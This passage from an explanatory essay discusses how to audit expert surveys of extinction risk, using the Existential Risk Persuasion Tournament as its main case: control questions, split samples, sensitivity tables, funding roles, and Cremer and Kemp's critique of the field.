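The reviewer can also ask the same question in a different way. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a wheel with an adjustable grey section. The expert chooses between winning a prize if the wheel stops on grey and winning it if the event happens, and the interviewer resizes the grey section until both seem equally likely. A prize for extinction would be worthless, but the interviewer can ask which is more likely. If someone has put extinction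 at 1% but says that drawing the one red ball from an urn of 1,000 is more likely, they don't really believe the 1%.

These tests catch mistakes within one person's answers. Someone who answers 0% to everything passes all of them.

### Different versions for different people

Split-sample tests catch some biases that are consistent within each person. The organiser can list AI first among the hazards for a random half of the panel and last for the other half, and can vary the form's list of rare events in the same way. To test labels, the organiser can show everyone the same argument but attribute it to an AI safety researcher for half of them and to a well-known sceptic for the rest. If worried participants find the argument more persuasive when it is attributed to the researcher, they are responding to something besides its content.

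The result is easiest to read as a ratio:

shift = median with version A ÷ median with version B

A shift of 3 means that version A tripled the estimate. Chance can also produce a shift, and its likely size can be roughly estimated from the 95% interval around the whole panel's median. Suppose the upper end of that interval is R times the lower end. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for half the panel is √2 times as wide, and the interval for the difference between two halves is wider by another factor of √2. Two halves that saw identical forms would therefore usually differ by no more than a factor of R.

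A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results noticed that, for total extinction risk, R was only about 2 for the superforecasters, 3 for the experts and 5 for the general existential risk specialists. If the institute had split the superforecasters into two groups and given each the questions in a different order, it could easily have detected a tenfold difference between their estimates, but could have missed a 1.5-fold one. With only 15 general specialists, it could have detected only a difference of about fivefold or more. Most expert panels are too small to test more than one or two features of the form this way, so the organiser might test the rest on the public first.

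### Questions with known answers

A shift between two versions doesn't show which is closer to the truth. For that the reviewer needs control questions, which ask about small probabilities that somebody has measured. They should use the same format as the extinction questions and must not appear among the examples on the form. Suppose a judge gives these answers for the lifetime risk of an American:

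| Cause of death | True chance | Answer | Answer ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accident | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| Bee or wasp sting | 0.002% | 0.1% | 50 |
| Lightning | 0.00033% | 0.05% | 150 |

The geometric mean of the last column is about 25, but the average hides the pattern. This judge is nearly right about cars and far too high on lightning. A straight line through the logarithms of these answers,

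log(answer) = a + b × log(truth),

has a slope b of about 0.47, so each tenfold fall in the true chance lowers the judge's answer only about threefold.

The line can't reliably correct an estimate of extinction risk. Reading it backwards would turn an estimate of 0.1% into about 1 in 60,000. Falconer and colleagues describe corrections of this kind, which learn an expert's bias from past estimates whose true values are now known. They point out that the technique is impossible without such estimates, and none exist for extinction. The judge may have overstated lightning because lightning deaths make the news, and nobody knows whether extinction is similarly prominent in people's minds.

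It is safer to use the controls to sort the judges by their accuracy. If those who were nearly right about stings and lightning put the probability of extinction at 0.05%, and those who were a hundred times too high put it at 5%, the form has probably inflated some of the higher estimates. If both groups say 1%, inflation is less likely. The comparison isn't proof, because people who know accident statistics may also differ from the others in what they know about pathogens or AI.

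Controls can also help researchers interpret answers of 0%. Of the 163 XPT participants who estimated the chance of extinction from AI, seven answered exactly 0%, and six of them were superforecasters. Five superforecasters also gave 0% for extinction from any cause. Someone who gives 0% for lightning as well is probably rounding, while someone who gives 1 in 300,000 for lightning and 0% for extinction seems to mean zero.

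The control questions could become anchors, since a person who has just thought about lightning may give a lower figure for extinction. Half the panel should answer the control questions before the extinction questions, and half afterwards.

### Dropping groups and asking again

Among all XPT participants, the median nonzero estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about 1%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. That 1% depends on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. A reviewer can recalculate the median with each group weighted equally, and again with each group left out in turn. Choosing to exclude zeros also changes the mix of participants, because almost everyone it removes is a superforecaster.

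Researchers also have to choose who counts as an expert. Two analysts classified the XPT's applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a participant, says he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. A reviewer could test his impression by giving everyone the same factual quiz about AI, and could then group participants by score instead of by label and compare the median forecasts again.

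The reviewer also checks whether dropouts biased the result. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, leaving 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. Dropouts are easier to check than people who never replied to the invitation, because they gave first forecasts, which the reviewer compares with the first forecasts of the people who stayed. If the experts who left had started at 1% and those who stayed at 5%, the final median would depend heavily on who was willing to spend four months arguing.

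Asking everyone again after a few weeks measures noise, as long as they can't see their old answers. If the noise is independent each time,

noise in one answer = standard deviation of the changes ÷ √2

Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is a factor of four. The noise in a single answer is then 0.42, or a factor of about 2.7. News may also have changed people's minds, so the control questions should appear again. Lightning is as dangerous in November as it was in October, so changes in those answers are mostly noise. If the extinction estimates change much more than the controls, the judges may have learned something in between.

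A serious accident between the two rounds would spoil the test. Falconer and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its security system after the system fails. The old estimate of the risk no longer describes the situation, so it may be better to ask the experts for a new one. If an AI agent does serious damage and governments tighten the rules a week later, experts could change their answers because of the damage, the rules or both.

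### How far each choice moves one estimate

A sensitivity table puts the results side by side. This one collects existing results about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe:

| Choice | Higher result | Lower result | Factor | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | AI experts: 3% | Superforecasters: 0.38% | 8 | XPT participants |
| Combining rule | Mean: 0.12% a year | Geometric mean: 0.0055% a year | 22 | XPT participants who didn't answer zero |
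| Scale and examples | Percentage, no examples: 2% | "1 in X", examples: 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | The public |
| Cause named in the question | Inability to control AI: 10% | AI advances in general: 5% | 2 | AI researchers |
| Time of asking | Before discussion: 25% | After discussion: 20% | 1.25 | The concerned side of the adversarial collaboration |

The third row includes both the scale and the examples because the institute changed them together in its public survey. The last two rows also cover outcomes other than extinction. Dates don't belong in the table because figures for different dates describe different events. The superforecasters' figure for 2100, for example, should be higher than their figure for 2050, and it is about 13 times as high.

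Multiplying the five factors gives about 260 million. Dividing the experts' 3% by that would give 1 in 9 billion, but none of the studies support that number, partly because the factors come from different groups of people. For example, nobody has repeated the scale experiment on experts.

The factors also overlap. Suppose all 29 AI experts said 3% and all 88 superforecasters said 0.38%. The mean would be 1.03% and the geometric mean 0.63%, which differ by a factor of 1.6. If the reviewer dropped either group, the two averages would be identical. In this example, the combining rule matters only because the groups disagree, so multiplying 1.6 by the factor of 8 between the groups would count that disagreement twice.

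And one choice can change the effect of another. With invented numbers for the "1 in X" format:

| | Percentage | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.3% |

When people answer in percentages, experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 8. Changing the answer format changes the experts' estimates by a factor of 3 but barely affects the superforecasters'. The highest and lowest figures in the table therefore differ by a factor of only 10, rather than the 24 that multiplying the two effects would give.

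The solution is to calculate the estimate for every combination of choices. Two groups, three rules for combining answers, two scales and two question orders give 24 estimates. A reviewer could then report, for example, that 20 of them fall between 0.2% and 4%, and explain which choices produce the other four. All 24 could still be too high or too low, so the true risk may lie outside their range.

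### Who wrote the questions and who paid

Data tests can't show why a question is missing. The XPT's main tournament had no question about extinction from pathogens, because its funders were concerned that the discussion could spread dangerous information. That may have been a good reason, but a reader who saw only the main tournament's results could have concluded from the omission that pathogens hardly matter. A reviewer should ask the organisers which questions they kept, which they cut, and who could veto a question.

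*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) separates three roles, which helps with such a review. The decision-maker owns the problem and wants to know about the uncertainties. The expert gives the assessments. The analyst finds the experts, defines the events and decides how to combine the answers. Keeping the roles apart makes the process more transparent, especially for public decisions, but costs more because it takes more specialists. In existential risk research, the analyst often works in the same small field as the experts, and the money may come from a foundation that already spends heavily on the hazard being assessed. The reviewer can record who filled each role, who paid them, and who edited the text that the public reads.

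An organiser can prevent some suspicion by registering a protocol, which means depositing a dated plan with a public registry before collecting any answers. The plan should state the exact wording of the questions, the recruitment rules, the treatment of zeros and incoherent answers, the rule for combining answers, and which figure will be the headline. Without a registered plan, an organiser with two groups can choose from at least 18 headline figures by reporting either group or both together, using any of three kinds of average, and keeping or dropping zeros.

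In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues proposed tournaments of this kind. Such a proposal helps readers understand what researchers are trying to do. For an audit, the plan must also commit the researchers to particular calculations, so that a reviewer can compare it with the published report line by line.

Publishing the data lets people check the results without being invited to. The counts of zeros and the 22-fold effect of the combining rule, for example, come from a reader's independent analysis of the XPT's forecasts. Some information has to stay private, such as an anonymous panelist's employer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, recommends independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. For a survey, that could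 mean publishing anonymous answers for everyone and showing names and interests only to a reviewer bound by confidentiality. The paper also points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, so a reviewer has no agreed standard for judging a company's estimate.

### The Unjournal's evaluation of the XPT

The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research papers, asked two people to assess the XPT's working paper. *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) is dated 29 July, and *Evaluation 2* is dated 1 August.

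The Unjournal later asked the AI model Claude to compare its evaluators' criticisms with the version that the *International Journal of Forecasting* published in 2025. The result, *Deep Analysis*, includes a warning that nobody has verified it, so its account should be read with some caution. It lists concerns about the wording of the questions, the definition of an expert, the lack of training and the methods for eliciting very small probabilities. The evaluators also thought the researchers should share their data, estimate how the forecasts depended on each other, and check for bias caused by people dropping out.

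One of their questions was whether showing participants "prior forecasts" had anchored them. The organisers could have tested this by hiding those forecasts from a random half of the participants and comparing how much each half's forecasts changed.

Another criticism was that the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly. A reader of the institute's announcement also remarked on how narrow the intervals were. Another replied that they describe what the median person in each group would forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Such an interval would shrink if the institute recruited ten thousand more superforecasters, even if none of them knew anything new about extinction.

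According to *Deep Analysis*, which tracked ten suggestions, the published version responded to three. The authors added a data statement with links to code, discussed how the tournament differed from a Delphi panel, and acknowledged that public commitments might have anchored people. Participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The authors wrote that this "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private, and suggested anonymous judgements at all four stages next time. The published version said less than the working paper about dropouts, question wording and rare events, perhaps because journals limit article length.

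The review may not have caused any of these changes. *Deep Analysis* gives a 20–35% chance that the review influenced any revision, but that is an AI model's guess about other people's motives. The journal's referees would probably have asked for a comparison with Delphi anyway, and the authors never replied to the evaluation in writing.

The evaluators reported almost two years after the last forecast, too late to anonymise the debate or train the participants. If reviewers had read the protocol in spring 2022, they could have changed the tournament as well as the paper about it.

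### People who worry about everything

The evaluators' request for measures of dependence matters because one of the XPT's main findings was that people who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological risks and nuclear weapons. In its announcement, the institute called the forecasts "highly correlated across topics" but gave no coefficients. A reviewer would want rank correlations, since a few people who answer 50% to everything can produce a strong ordinary correlation by themselves.

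A general disposition to see danger may explain why the estimates are related even though the hazards seem to have little to do with each other. A reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, and that the worried ones may also score higher on neuroticism. He took the high dropout rate among the experts as a sign that joining had been an odd choice for them. He proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a third group, made up of academics who work on unrelated subjects and whose time is worth about as much as the experts'. A participant replied that he had stayed because he had made a commitment, wanted more forecasting in the world, and liked the prize money.

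The other possibility is that the estimates share a belief about the world. For any hazard that would cause a global catastrophe on the way to extinction,

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction if there is a catastrophe)

Someone who thinks survivors would rarely recover will give a high second factor for nuclear war, pathogens and AI. Someone who distrusts governments might give a higher first factor for all three. Neither view is a bias, and either could be correct.

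The published medians allow only a rough test of these explanations, because the ratio of two medians isn't the same as the median of individual ratios. For all causes together, the experts' median for extinction was 30% of their median for catastrophe, compared with 11% for the superforecasters. The two groups' sixfold disagreement about extinction therefore combines a 2.2-fold disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe with a 2.7-fold disagreement about the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. This is consistent with different beliefs about recovery. For AI, the shares were 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so most of the disagreement about extinction came from disagreement about whether a catastrophe would happen.

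Comparing the superforecasters with Toby Ord is a better test of disposition:

| Hazard | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |

Ord nearly agrees with the superforecasters about nuclear war, even though his figure covers more outcomes. If he were simply more inclined to worry, his estimates for nuclear war, AI and pathogens should all be higher than theirs by roughly the same factor. He must believe something specific about AI and pathogens that they don't.

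The comparison between the XPT's own groups is less clear. The institute reported that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As ratios, the gaps for extinction are almost the same. The nuclear experts' median was 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' median for nuclear war, and the AI experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' median for AI. Perhaps both fields attract worried people, or perhaps superforecasters give low figures for any event without precedent. Specific beliefs clearly matter, but a general difference in how the groups judge danger or use small numbers probably does too.

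Control questions could separate these explanations. Let x be people's estimates for AI, y their estimates for nuclear war, and z how much they inflate risks such as lightning. The correlation between x and y that remains after allowing for z is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²)]

If AI and nuclear estimates correlated at 0.6, and each correlated at 0.7 with inflation on the controls, the correlation remaining after adjusting for that inflation would be 0.22. Most of the link would then come from how people use the scale or react to any danger. If the remaining correlation stayed near 0.6, the reviewer could ask everyone about recovery after a catastrophe and repeat the calculation with those answers as z.

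### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, think bias enters before anyone answers a question. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the field's most influential framework, which they call the techno-utopian approach, makes the study of extinction depend on a moral outlook that few people share and that places a very high value on a vast, technologically advanced future. If an existential catastrophe is defined as a loss of humanity's potential, somebody has to decide what that potential is. A stable farming society that lasted a million years could count as a disaster or a success, depending on the version of this view.

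Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field divides risks into arbitrary categories and makes too little use of established risk assessment, which covers societies' exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard itself. A panel that estimates the risks from AI, pathogens and nuclear war separately can overlook a disaster in which several moderate problems weaken a society that would have survived any one of them. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of the far future, include people with more varied values, and give the public more say. They worry that people who believe everything is at stake will support extreme measures to prevent a catastrophe.

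In a post accompanying the paper, they described the field's dependence on a few funders. Some senior scholars had told them privately that researchers who criticised prominent effective altruists could lose their funding. If that fear is common, researchers will publish fewer objections than they have, and an auditor who reads only published work won't notice.

A common reply to the moral objection is that nobody needs an unusual philosophy to oppose extinction, since it would kill everyone alive. This is a good defence of questions with a plain threshold, such as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but not of questions about lost potential, which do depend on such a philosophy.

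The field's defenders can say that most research areas attract people who already care about the subject, and that this doesn't make their conclusions false. The XPT provides some support for this defence. Few of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, yet they, like the experts, put extinction from AI well above extinction from nuclear war. So the movement can't be the only source of that ranking, though it may have contributed to the experts' much higher figures. A reviewer could learn more by comparing the experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't. That comparison still wouldn't detect bias in the choice of hazards, which the organisers made before either group arrived.

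The funding objection also has a partial answer. Open Philanthropy funded the adversarial collaboration, in which half the participants were sceptics, though its staff also recommended some of the reading. Funders could go further by paying for audits through a body that picks the reviewers itself and publishes whatever they find.

Most of Cremer and Kemp's proposals for more democracy concern which losses matter and which dangers deserve a study, not the probabilities themselves. This makes them less open to the objection that giving voters more say could make the estimates worse because voters know less than specialists about pathogens or AI.

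### What the auditor also believes

Tests for bias can miss an error that everyone involved shares. Suppose everyone who works on extinction assumes that a million survivors of any disaster could feed themselves and eventually rebuild. The judges and the people who wrote the questions all learned this from the same few books. The judges' answers are coherent and barely change with the response scale or question order. The control questions reveal no problems, and dropping any group of judges doesn't change the median. The organisers registered their protocol and followed it, and the reviewer, who has read the same books, has no objections.

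Adding a reviewer from another field, such as a historian of famine, makes it more likely that somebody will question the assumption, but this only helps if the reviewer happens to doubt it and the organisers listen. If the assumption is wrong and nobody doubts it, every estimate is too low, and the audit's results are the same as if the assumption were right.
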